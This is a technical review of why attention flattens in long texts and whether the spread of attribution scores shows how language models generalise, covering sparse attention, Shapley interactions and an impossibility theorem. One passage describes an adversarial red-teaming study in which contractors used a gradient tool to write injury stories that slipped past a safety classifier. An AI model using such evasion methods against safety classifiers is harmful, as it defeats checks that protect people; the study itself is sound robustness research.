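The answer to many questions depends on only a small part of the input, as when a classifier rightly relies on "terrific". If one sentence in a 10,000-word report gives a river's secret code, a model asked for the code should rely on that sentence and ignore the rest, since any influence from the other sentences can only do harm. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, call a function sharp if its output depends on a fixed number of inputs, however many inputs there are. Taking the maximum of a list is sharp because one item determines the result, whereas an average depends on every item. For sharp tasks, a competent model should produce concentrated scores, so diffuse scores are a symptom of failure.

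Most of the evidence for this view concerns attention weights, which are not themselves attribution scores. It starts from a simple piece of arithmetic.

### Why attention flattens as inputs grow

An attention head gives every token $j$ a raw score, or logit, $z_j$. Softmax then sets the weight $a_i$ to $e^{z_i}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all $n$ tokens. Suppose the highest and lowest logits differ by at most $D$. Each of the other $n-1$ tokens then has a logit of at least $z_{\max} - D$, and so adds at least $e^{z_{\max}-D}$ to the sum. The largest weight therefore has an upper limit:

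$$a_{\max} \le \frac{e^{z_{\max}}}{e^{z_{\max}} + (n-1)\,e^{z_{\max}-D}} = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n - 1}$$

*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) gives the same bound in a slightly different form. If $D$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the bound falls towards zero.

To find realistic values of $D$, Veličković and colleagues ran two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The gap $D$ averaged 5.69 over the heads of the smaller model and 5.82 over those of the larger one. With $D = 5.7$, $e^D$ is about 299, so the largest possible weight is $299/398$, or 0.75, for 100 tokens and $299/10{,}298$, or 0.029, for 10,000 tokens. If the top weight reaches this limit and the other tokens share the rest equally, normalised entropy rises from 0.37 to 0.99.

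Individual heads differ widely from the average, however. The widest gap in the smaller Gemma model was 14.78, which still gives a limit of 0.996 at 10,000 tokens. Veličković and colleagues prove that the logits have fixed bounds in any transformer with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers, so the attention of every head that attends to the whole input must eventually flatten as the input grows. The theorem does not establish whether this happens at lengths people use.

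They also tested the effect on a small network with a single attention head. Each input was a set of items, each with a random number between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels. The network had to give the label of the item with the highest number. They trained it on sets of 5 to 16 items. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 81.3% with 256, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, where guessing gives 10%. The attention weights flattened as the sets grew.

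As the sets grew, attention flattened, but the highest values also got closer together. The gap between the two highest of $n$ random numbers averages $1/(n+1)$, so it shrinks from about 0.06 with 16 items to 0.00006 with 16,384. When Veličković and colleagues sharpened the trained network's attention, accuracy rose only to 57.7% with 1,024 items and 14.0% with 16,384. Sharpening increases the differences between logits but keeps their order, so it can't put the right item first if an item with a similar value already has a higher logit.

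### What sharper and sparser attention changes

Nakanishi's remedy, Scalable-Softmax, multiplies the logits by $s \ln n$, where each head learns its own $s$. This replaces $e^{z}$ with $n^{sz}$. If the top logit leads the second by a gap $g$, the top weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1 + (n-1)\,n^{-sg}}$$

When $g$ exceeds $1/s$, the second term in the denominator shrinks as $n$ grows and the weight approaches 1, but attention still flattens when all the logits lie within $1/s$ of each other. A head can therefore stay concentrated in a long text only if one token's logit is clearly higher than the rest.

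Nakanishi trained models with 162 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens, then tested them on longer texts containing a hidden sentence that linked a city to a seven-digit number. The model with Scalable-Softmax could retrieve the number from texts about ten times the training length, while the ordinary model could retrieve it only from short ones. In texts of 8,000 tokens, retrieval usually succeeded when some head put a lot of attention on the number. The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because Nakanishi changed a setting of the models' position encoding by a factor of 50 before the test, and this damaged the ordinary model even on short texts.

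Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace softmax with a function called $\alpha$-entmax:

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha - 1)z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $[\cdot]_+$ turns negative numbers into zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold that makes the weights sum to one. Tokens below the threshold get no weight, so adding irrelevant text need not reduce the relevant token's weight. In an adaptive version, each head also learns how its sharpness should change with length.

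The table gives their accuracy in per cent. In the recall task, small models trained on 64 tokens had to find the values for given keys. In the retrieval task, language models trained on 2,048 tokens had to find one hidden item in a long text.

| Type of attention | Recall, 4,096 tokens | Recall, 16,384 tokens | Recall, 65,536 tokens | Retrieval, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 80.2 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
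| Top 32 tokens only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | not reported |
| Scalable-Softmax | 98.3 | 90.6 | 26.7 | 75.2 |
| Entmax, fixed sharpness | 92.7 | 66.8 | 9.3 | 1.2 |
| Entmax, adaptive sharpness | 99.6 | 99.0 | 95.3 | 97.4 |

The adaptive version is far better than softmax on both tasks, which supports the view that dispersed attention limits these models. But sparsity alone doesn't explain the gain, because restricting attention to 32 tokens made recall fail completely, and entmax with fixed sharpness did worse than softmax at the first two lengths. Softmax was still 97.8% accurate at 64 times its training length, so attention can lose a lot of sharpness before accuracy falls much.

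Theoretical work also implies that there is no single degree of concentration that a competent model should have. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified model in which scaling the logits by too little makes all tokens' representations collapse into a single direction, while scaling them by too much stops the tokens from exchanging information. The critical scaling factor in that model is $\log n$. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many other tokens have logits close to the highest, and can range from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$.

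Tests on trained language models also link flat attention to poor retrieval. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 345 million parameters on texts of 8,192 tokens. In the model with ordinary full attention, mean attention entropy rose from 4.44 nats at that length to 7.07 nats at eight times the length. These values correspond to attention spread evenly over about 85 tokens and nearly 1,200 tokens. Multiplying the queries by a factor that grew slowly with length halved the increase and, at 32,000 tokens, largely restored two of the three kinds of retrieval tested. Because this change needed no retraining, it is fairly direct evidence that flattening caused part of the failure. *Learning to Focus* (2025) reports long-context gains from training with sharper attention, and *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve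 In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find one document among very many to the same flattening.

A correlation between entropy and errors is weaker evidence. *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (2024) examines models that encode the pieces of a long text separately to save computation. With Llama-3.1-8B, higher attention entropy accompanied worse results, with a correlation of about 0.95 in absolute value. But separate encoding also shortened the vectors that attention compares with the query, and damage to those vectors could have caused both the high entropy and the errors.

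### Competing statements in long texts

The bound on attention depends on the number of tokens, but the actual weights depend on how well the other tokens score. One token that scores close to the relevant one can take as much attention as hundreds of irrelevant tokens. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tried to separate the two effects. Each test text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for that code. Liu kept the length and the position of the statement fixed and changed only the text around it. Some texts had neutral filler, such as random words or a repeated sentence. Others had statements in the same format about nouns drawn at random from a list of 51.

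Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, still had 96% to 99% accuracy at 32,000 tokens when the filler was neutral. With competing statements, its accuracy was 11% to 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu concludes that competing content matters far more than length in retrieval.

Most of the loss in accuracy came from statements that gave the same noun a different code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested were 97% to 100% accurate without such a contradiction and 25% to 52% accurate with at least one. Statements about other nouns had little effect. This affects how to interpret the result, because a contradiction leaves the question without a clear answer. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7730, nothing in the text marks the first as correct.

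A reader who gave both codes equal probability would lose $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, of log probability on the intended one. An even split among three codes would lose 1.10 nats. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 nats with one contradiction and 2.24 with two, so any sensible reader would have lost about half as much. The rest is a weakness of the model, but the headline accuracy figures exaggerate it. Every text of 4,096 tokens or more in the competing condition contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how much competition affects performance at those lengths when the question is still answerable.

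Liu also measured the share of attention, $a^*$, that the right statement kept, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short text. Across the five models, $\log(1/a^*)$ explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, while the logarithm of the text's length explained 2% to 8%. But in texts without contradictions, $\log(1/a^*)$ explained only 2% to 10%, so it mostly reflects the effect of contradictions. Liu did not change the attention directly and presents the link as predictive, not causal.

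Flattened attention can't explain every failure in long texts. When Liu hid the neutral filler from attention but left the right statement at its original distance from the question, accuracy fell by 46 percentage points at 32,000 tokens, even though the filler could no longer draw attention away from the statement. Liu suggests the cause is the long gap in positions, which doesn't occur in the model's training. Some visible filler also lowers accuracy. On multiple-choice exam questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

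*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) explains why a few distractors can do so much harm. In its model of attention, a distractor token whose logit is $\Delta$ below the target's gets $e^{-\Delta}$ times as much attention as the target. Suppose easy distractors are 6 below the target and hard ones are 2 below. A hard token then gets $e^4$, or about 55, times as much attention as an easy one. If the distractors greatly outnumber the target, making 5% of them hard cuts the target's weight to 27% of its original value. Making the other 95% hard as well cuts it to 2%, so most of the loss comes from the first 5%.

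Adding more distractors also makes it more likely that at least one of them scores very high. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) models this with extreme-value statistics, but the theory's assumptions held only approximately in the paper's tests on an open model.

### Adversarial training and sparser attributions

Evidence about attribution itself comes from adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples altered within a set limit to make its errors as large as possible. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, show why this should concentrate the scores in a model with one layer of weights $w$. If the adversary may move each feature by up to $\varepsilon$, its best choice is to move every feature by the full amount against the correct answer.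 The loss becomes

$$g\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y\,(w \cdot x)\big)$$

where $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, and $g$ is a function that increases with the error. The extra term $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ charges the model for every weight it uses. A feature whose average association with the label is below $\varepsilon$ costs more than it contributes, so training pushes its weight towards zero. In such a model, a feature with no weight gets no integrated-gradients attribution either.

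The effect also appeared in deep networks. Chalasani and colleagues measured the Gini index of integrated-gradients scores, which is higher when the scores are less spread out. Adversarial training raised the index by 0.06 on images of handwritten digits and by 0.08 on small photographs, while ordinary test accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On tabular data for detecting spam emails, the index rose by 0.17.

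Here the diffuse model depends on unreliable cues. Ordinary training leaves it with many weak features, each slightly useful, which an adversary can exploit all at once. This directly challenges the idea that diffuse attribution indicates robustness. But Chalasani and colleagues used images and tables, not language, and resistance to tiny numerical changes is different from correct behaviour on a shifted test set. An ordinary penalty on large weights also raised the index by 0.15 on the spam data without any adversary, so sparse scores don't show that a model had adversarial training.

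In a related experiment, Elimadi (2026, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*) continued training two copies of GPT-2 on the same billion tokens, one normally and the other with adversarial changes to its word embeddings. Elimadi then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that represent a model's internal activity as a small set of active features from a large collection. On the test task, both models completed sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name over 99% of the time.

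The adversarially trained model needed 276 internal features to account for 90% of the attribution, compared with 343 for the other model. These counts don't directly measure how many input words either model relied on. The adversarially trained model's attribution was more concentrated by number of features, but slightly more spread out as a share of active features, at 23.1% of 1,196 compared with 21.3% of 1,612.

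Fewer features didn't always go with better performance either. On a second task, choosing a year later than a given one, the adversarially trained model needed 63 features instead of 90 but scored 0.44 instead of 0.67.

### The right words and the wrong ones

Researchers who distrust concentrated scores can accept nearly all of this. They objected to the models with planted dates because the dates had nothing to do with whether a review was positive. That objection doesn't apply to concentration on the sentence that gives the river's code. Suppose one model puts 80% of its attribution on that sentence and another puts 80% on a sentence about a lake, and both divide the rest equally among the remaining sentences. The two sets of scores have the same entropy, Gini index and top share, but only the first model is using the evidence.

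Hu and colleagues found something close to this in practice. They compared HiLS and NSA, two sparse designs that select a limited number of text blocks and then attend to the tokens within them, using the same position encoding for both. At eight times the training length, mean attention entropy had changed by only 0.20 nats in HiLS and 0.31 in NSA, compared with 2.64 in full attention. Judged by entropy alone, both sparse designs should have worked well on long texts.

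| Finding one hidden item | HiLS | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Right block ranked first somewhere in the model, 8,000 tokens | 97% | 29% |
| Right block ranked first somewhere in the model, 64,000 tokens | 98% | 10% |
| Correct answers, 8,000 tokens | 100% | 89% |
| Correct answers, 32,000 tokens | 100% | 25% |
| Correct answers, 512,000 tokens | 99% | 0% |

NSA's attention stayed about as concentrated as before but fell increasingly on the wrong blocks, which shows that stable, concentrated attention is not enough for good retrieval. The comparison doesn't prove that ranking alone caused the failure, because the two designs differ in other ways and NSA seldom ranked the right block first even at its training length.

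Two further results support the reply. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, gave models fewer but wider attention heads while keeping the number of parameters the same. In models with 600 million parameters, the average score on a set of long-context tasks rose from 31 to 41 out of 100, and differences in the sharpness of attention did not fully explain the gain.

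Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased attention to function words such as articles and prepositions by 16% to 24% at short distances. This had no effect on two small models, and its mixed effects on a third roughly cancelled out. They redirected attention to a fixed class of words rather than to the words that held the answer, so the result counts against moving attention indiscriminately but not against moving it to the right place.

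Even Liu's $a^*$ measures location, since it records the attention on one known statement but not how the rest of the attention is distributed. Calculating it requires knowing in advance which words are relevant. This is easy when an experimenter has hidden the answer in the text, which is also why hidden messages are useful for testing attribution methods. It is much harder for a film review, where people may disagree about which words justify the label, or for a pair of sentences whose relation depends on nearly every word in both.

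## The view that the spread of scores cannot reveal how a model generalises

Spread may be unable to distinguish relevant words from irrelevant ones. A more sceptical view is that even if every token's score is computed exactly, the scores leave open how a model will behave on other inputs. Several researchers have proved results of this kind about attribution scores in general. These results also apply to spread, because it depends only on the scores and can't contain information that they lack.

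### Four models with the same scores

Four hypothetical models each take an input of five tokens. The averaging model treats each token as a weak cue and outputs the fraction of the cues that are present. The memorising model outputs 1 only if all five tokens match a string from its training data. The keyword model outputs 1 if a certain keyword appears anywhere, and its input is that keyword repeated five times. The parity model outputs 1 if the number of tokens present is odd.

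All four models output 0 when every token is masked and 1 when none is. A token's Shapley value is the average change in output when it is restored, if the tokens are restored one at a time in a random order. In the averaging model, each restored token adds 0.2. The memorising model's output changes only when the last token is restored, and each token comes last in a fifth of the orders, so its Shapley value is also 0.2. The same is true of the keyword model, whose output changes only when the first token is restored. The parity model's output alternates between 1 and 0 as tokens are restored, so each token's Shapley value is (1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/5, which is again 0.2.

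| Model | Shapley value of each token | Leave-one-out score of each token | Output with 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 |
| Memorising | 0.2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| Keyword | 0.2 | 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Parity | 0.2 | 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The normalised entropy of the Shapley values is 1 in every case, the highest possible. The same is true of any model whose output depends only on how many of the five tokens are present and is 0 with none and 1 with all five, whatever it outputs for one to four tokens. Shapley values add up to the total change in the output, and tokens with identical roles get identical values, so each token gets 0.2.

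Leave-one-out scores separate the models better, but only by the size of the scores. Measuring spread means dividing each score by the sum of the scores. This turns both the 0.2s and the 1s into equal shares, and leaves the keyword model with no shares to measure. The memorising and parity models have the same scores even before the division. The outputs with two and three tokens kept are enough to separate all four models. Researchers also run this kind of test on real models.

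The four models would behave very differently on new texts. The averaging model still outputs 0.6 if only three of its five cues are present, so it can cope with some rewording. It would probably generalise to a shifted test set if the cues are honest words of praise, but not if they are habits of one website's writers. The memorising model outputs 0 as soon as one word changes. The keyword model gives a 1 to any review that contains its keyword, even a hostile one. Adding or removing any token flips the parity model's output, which makes no sense for a film review. But if the task is to decide whether a row of ones has an odd length, the parity model is the only one of the four that has learned it.

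Scoring more inputs is of limited help. If an analyst removes one of the five tokens and computes scores for the shorter text, each remaining token scores 0.2 in the averaging model, 0.25 in the keyword model and 0 in the other two. The scores now differ because they add up to the model's output, which the analyst could have read directly. The spread is still perfectly even in both the averaging and keyword models.

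### Interactions between tokens

The four models differ in how they combine tokens, and one score per token can't represent that. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, although the praise comes from the two words' joint effect, which is called an interaction.

One definition compares the output for a group of tokens with the outputs for all its smaller parts. With $f(x_T)$ for the output when only the tokens in $T$ are intact, the interaction of a group $S$ is

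$$I_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|} f(x_T)$$

The interaction between two tokens is the output with both, minus the outputs with each one alone, plus the output with neither. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) restates a theorem that the full set of interactions reproduces the model's output on every masked version of the input. Each of those outputs equals the output for the fully masked text plus the interactions of every group whose tokens are all intact.

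The table gives the interaction of each group in the four models, by the size of the group.

| Model | One token | Two | Three | Four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Memorising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Keyword | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | −2 | 4 | −8 | 16 |

The keyword model's pairs score −1 because the second copy of the keyword is redundant. Shapley values hide all these differences because they divide each interaction equally among its tokens and then sum each token's shares. A token in the parity model belongs to four pairs, six triples, four groups of four and the full set, so its Shapley value is 1 − 4 + 8 − 8 + 3.2, or 0.2.

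An interaction index scores groups of tokens as well as single tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one such index, Shapley–Taylor, as an extension of Shapley values to subsets up to a chosen size. If that size is two, each token's score is the change it makes on its own, and the pairs share the rest. For the averaging model, each token scores 0.2 and each pair scores 0. For the memorising model, each token scores 0 and each pair scores 0.1. But for both the keyword and parity models, each token scores 1 and each pair scores −0.4, so scoring pairs still does not distinguish these two models.

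Scoring every group of tokens quickly becomes impossible. Five tokens have 31 groups, 20 tokens have about a million, and *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) notes that the computation needed for some exact indices grows as $2^n$. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, avoids this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It describes the output as a sum of parity functions, each determined by whether the number of masked tokens in a particular group is odd or even. SPEX chooses masks so that each batch of outputs combines the unknown interactions into sets, most of which should contain at most one large interaction. Further masks flip the sign of that interaction in a pattern that identifies its tokens. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages sent over noisy channels.

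SPEX can handle about 1,000 input units, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. Kang and colleagues report that it predicts a model's outputs on randomly masked texts up to 20% better than methods that score each unit separately. In one question-answering example with 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction it found was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary.

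They also tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on an altered trolley problem with the trolley heading away from the five people. The model wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two occurrences and the words "pulling" and "lever" that contributed to the error, which suggests that the model was responding to the famous version of the puzzle. This resembles the memorising model, but it is a single case. Describing the same situation in other words would be a direct test.

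The four imaginary models also show how to detect that single-token scores are inadequate. Kang and colleagues measure the quality of an explanation with $R^2$, which is 1 if the explanation predicts every masked output and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average output. For all four models, adding up the Shapley values predicts an output of $k/5$ when $k$ tokens are present. That gives an $R^2$ of 1 for the averaging model, −0.2 for the parity model and −7.9 for each of the others. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the $R^2$ of Shapley values also falls below zero on real texts. A linear model fitted to the masked outputs does much better, and adding interactions improves on that by roughly 15% to 25%.

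ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. It relies on a pattern that Butler and colleagues found in 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task: when a group of tokens has an important interaction, over 80% of the groups made by dropping one token do too. The parity model breaks this pattern because, in the representation SPEX uses, its only sizeable interaction involves all five tokens. A method that builds large interactions from smaller ones would probably miss it.

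Some researchers think that interactions can reveal generalisation directly. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) reports that high-order interactions, which involve many inputs, carry over from training to test examples less well than interactions among few. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) proposes two warning signs of poor generalisation: many high-order interactions, and positive and negative interactions that nearly cancel. Of the four models, only the averaging model would show neither. According to *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), high-order interactions are usually close to zero in early language models such as LLaMA-7B.

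These warning signs seem better suited to detecting memorisation than shortcuts, because a one-word shortcut is the simplest possible interaction and carries over perfectly to test data from the same source. The signs could also raise false alarms, since a review with five genuine words of praise, any one of which would justify a positive label, produces the same cancelling pattern as the keyword model.

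Interactions can also change with details that should not matter. Qin and colleagues gave 50 open language models multiple-choice questions and made small changes to the surrounding prompt, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Even when a model's answer stayed the same, most of the notable interactions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. Part of this could be due to how interactions are calculated. An interaction among eight words is computed by adding and subtracting 256 outputs, so small independent errors in those outputs produce an error about 16 times as large.

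Even a perfect list of interactions covers only masked versions of one text, so it can't show whether the averaging model would accept a synonym for one of its cues.

### The impossibility theorem

The problem extends beyond the four models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it is general for a large class of methods, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline inputs. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

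The theorem concerns an analyst who wants to know how the output changes as one feature varies within a window around its current value. There are two candidate behaviours, for example that the output rises or that it falls. The analyst sees only the attribution scores and chooses between them, perhaps with some randomness. Specificity is the probability of a correct choice when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the same probability for the second. Both are worst cases over all the models that behave in that way. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

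$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature takes continuous values around the input, and some of the baseline lies outside the window but within the feature's range. Second, the class of possible models includes functions that have the chosen behaviour inside the window and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption.

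A case with one feature shows how the proof works. Let the input be 0, the baseline 2 and the window from −1 to 1. One model's output equals the feature up to 1, then falls linearly to 0 at the baseline. The other model's output is the negative of this. Completeness fixes the score at $f(0) - f(2)$, which is 0 for both models, even though one output rises throughout the window and the other falls. Changing the slope beyond 1 can give either model any other score without changing its output within the window. With several features, Bilodeau and colleagues add up functions like these, and linearity lets them set each score separately. Any pattern of scores, even or concentrated, can therefore accompany either behaviour.

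Applying the theorem to text takes some care. Word embeddings are continuous, and Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to work for discrete inputs with more than a few values. But a token that is only ever present or masked has no window of values to examine. The four-model example shows something similar for Shapley values in this two-state case.

The guarantee also concerns the worst model in the class, which training might never produce, so the theorem doesn't exclude a statistical link between spread and generalisation among models that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore checked whether the methods do better in practice than the theorem guarantees, training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In nearly all the tests, Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing at whether the output rose with a feature or was sensitive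 to it. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test language models or measure spread.

Models can still be studied in other ways. Attribution works for linear models, and the plain gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. On some of the tabular datasets, gradients and LIME did much better than guessing. Running the model repeatedly also works. If the output can't change faster than the feature does, Bilodeau and colleagues' formula implies that five runs have a 92% chance of detecting that a feature can move the output by 0.01 within a window of 0.05. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features, though, and their example with ten features at once needs about 20,000 runs for a chance above 90%.

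Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a similar result in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They call an explanation informative if it tells someone who has already seen the prediction more about what the model could predict on a random sample of other inputs. By this definition, exact Shapley values are completely uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative once the depth is limited. The scores at one point depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can produce any predictions on a finite sample without changing those scores.

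Their theory covers tabular data, and they show that a finite number of explanations has the same weakness as a single one. Anyone who infers generalisation from diffuse scores therefore has to make an assumption about the functions that training tends to produce, which may be reasonable but doesn't follow from the scores.

### Searching for an unknown shortcut

Analysts often want to find a model's shortcuts without knowing what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help with this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class as a cue. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes changed its answer to the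 cued class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no cue did so more than 10% of the time.

They compared the models' attribution maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays that contained the tag, three common gradient methods produced maps for the faulty model that scored 0.65 to 0.67 against an ideal map of the tag alone, so the methods could confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. But the maps for the sound model, which didn't use the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.56 against the same ideal map, so an analyst could easily raise a false alarm. The methods worked poorly on the blurred background even when the analyst knew about it. Of the three cues, the blurred background is the closest to a diffuse shortcut in text.

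Adebayo and colleagues also compared faulty and sound models on images without the cue, which an analyst unaware of the cue would probably examine. They conclude that the maps don't reveal a tag or stripes in this situation. Their results are less clear than that, because the similarity between the two models' maps for the same three methods on the hand X-rays was 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but an analyst with only one model has nothing to compare them with, and would not know that a hospital tag was the reason. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broad conclusion and argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

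Adebayo and colleagues tested the practical question more directly. They showed 200 people a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use. Half the groups were warned about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
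|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Attribution maps lowered the faulty model's rating by a point compared with no explanation, but only to 3, which means undecided. Only people who had both a warning and scores for named concepts tended to reject the model. The study used images and didn't ask anyone to judge spread. But if people who can see where the attribution lies don't reliably recognise an unfamiliar cue, a single number for its spread is unlikely to help them more.

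### Attribution as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of attribution can accept all this and still use the scores to decide what to test. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) provide an example in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. Their language classifier read continuations of short stories and was supposed to reject any that introduced an injury. Contractors tried to write continuations with injuries that it would accept. One that got through never mentions a wound. After a character insists on being fine, another points to the character's hand and says it is the only one.

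Ziegler and colleagues sped up the search with a tool that highlighted the tokens with the largest gradient norms. When a contractor clicked on a token, the tool ranked plausible replacements by how much each lowered the injury score. The contractor could then choose one, check that the text still described an injury, and continue from there.

| Classifier | Minutes per failure found, without the tool | With the tool |
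|---|---|---|
| Before training on such failures | 20 | 13 |
| After training on such failures | 44 | 26 |

The tool reduced the time by 35% for the original classifier and 41% for the improved one. Ziegler and colleagues did not measure how much of the reduction came from the highlighting and how much from the list of replacements, so the attribution scores may have contributed only a little. The list works by running the classifier on edited text.

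The experiment also shows why this kind of search is useful. On about 100,000 ordinary held-out story continuations, the original classifier and the improved one each missed two of the 2,447 injuries, but contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure in the improved one.

The same approach would expose three of the four imaginary models. The analyst uses the scores to find the five tokens, then edits them. Changing one word takes the memorising model from 1 to 0, putting the keyword into a hostile review makes the keyword model output 1, and deleting two tokens instead of one restores the parity model's output. The averaging model is harder to test, because the analyst has to find texts in which its five cues no longer match the right answer.

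## Whether the spread comes from the model or from the attribution method

Attribution scores can guide further tests only if they reflect the model. When classifier B's scores are spread over a dozen words, the classifier may use all of them, or it may use only two or three while the attribution method assigns the rest of the score to words that make no difference. To tell which is happening, researchers need cases where they already know which words matter.

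### A password in irrelevant text

In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built such a case by hiding one sentence in a long text. The sentence gives "Yin" as the password to the zone of Hagazin, an invented place, so the model can't know the answer from its training. The prompt opens with general instructions (the system prompt) and ends by asking for the password. Everything else is irrelevant prose, such as an essay about taking earplugs to an island.

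After checking that the model answers "Yin", Zhang and colleagues score every token for its effect on that word and compute the hit ratio:

$$\text{hit ratio} = \frac{\text{score on the system prompt, secret sentence and question}}{\text{total score}}$$

Zhang and colleagues varied the length of the text and averaged the results over different positions of the secret sentence. The table gives hit ratios as percentages. TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, and TDD uses the model's distributions over output tokens. AtMan alters the attention to each token and records the effect, while AT2 is the calibrated attention method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. ABO is Zhang and colleagues' own method.

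| Method | LLaMA-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | LLaMA-2-7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral-7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 0.7 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 1.2 |
| Input times gradient | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 1.8 |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 3.7 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 3.1 |
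| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 5.6 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 15.4 |

Even at the shortest length tested, the existing methods put more than half of the score on the irrelevant prose. They misplaced 94% to 99% of it at 10,000 tokens on Mistral-7B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The runs on LLaMA-2-7B stop at 4,000 tokens. The hit ratio is also a lenient measure, because a method that put the whole score on the system prompt and none of it on the secret sentence would get 100%.

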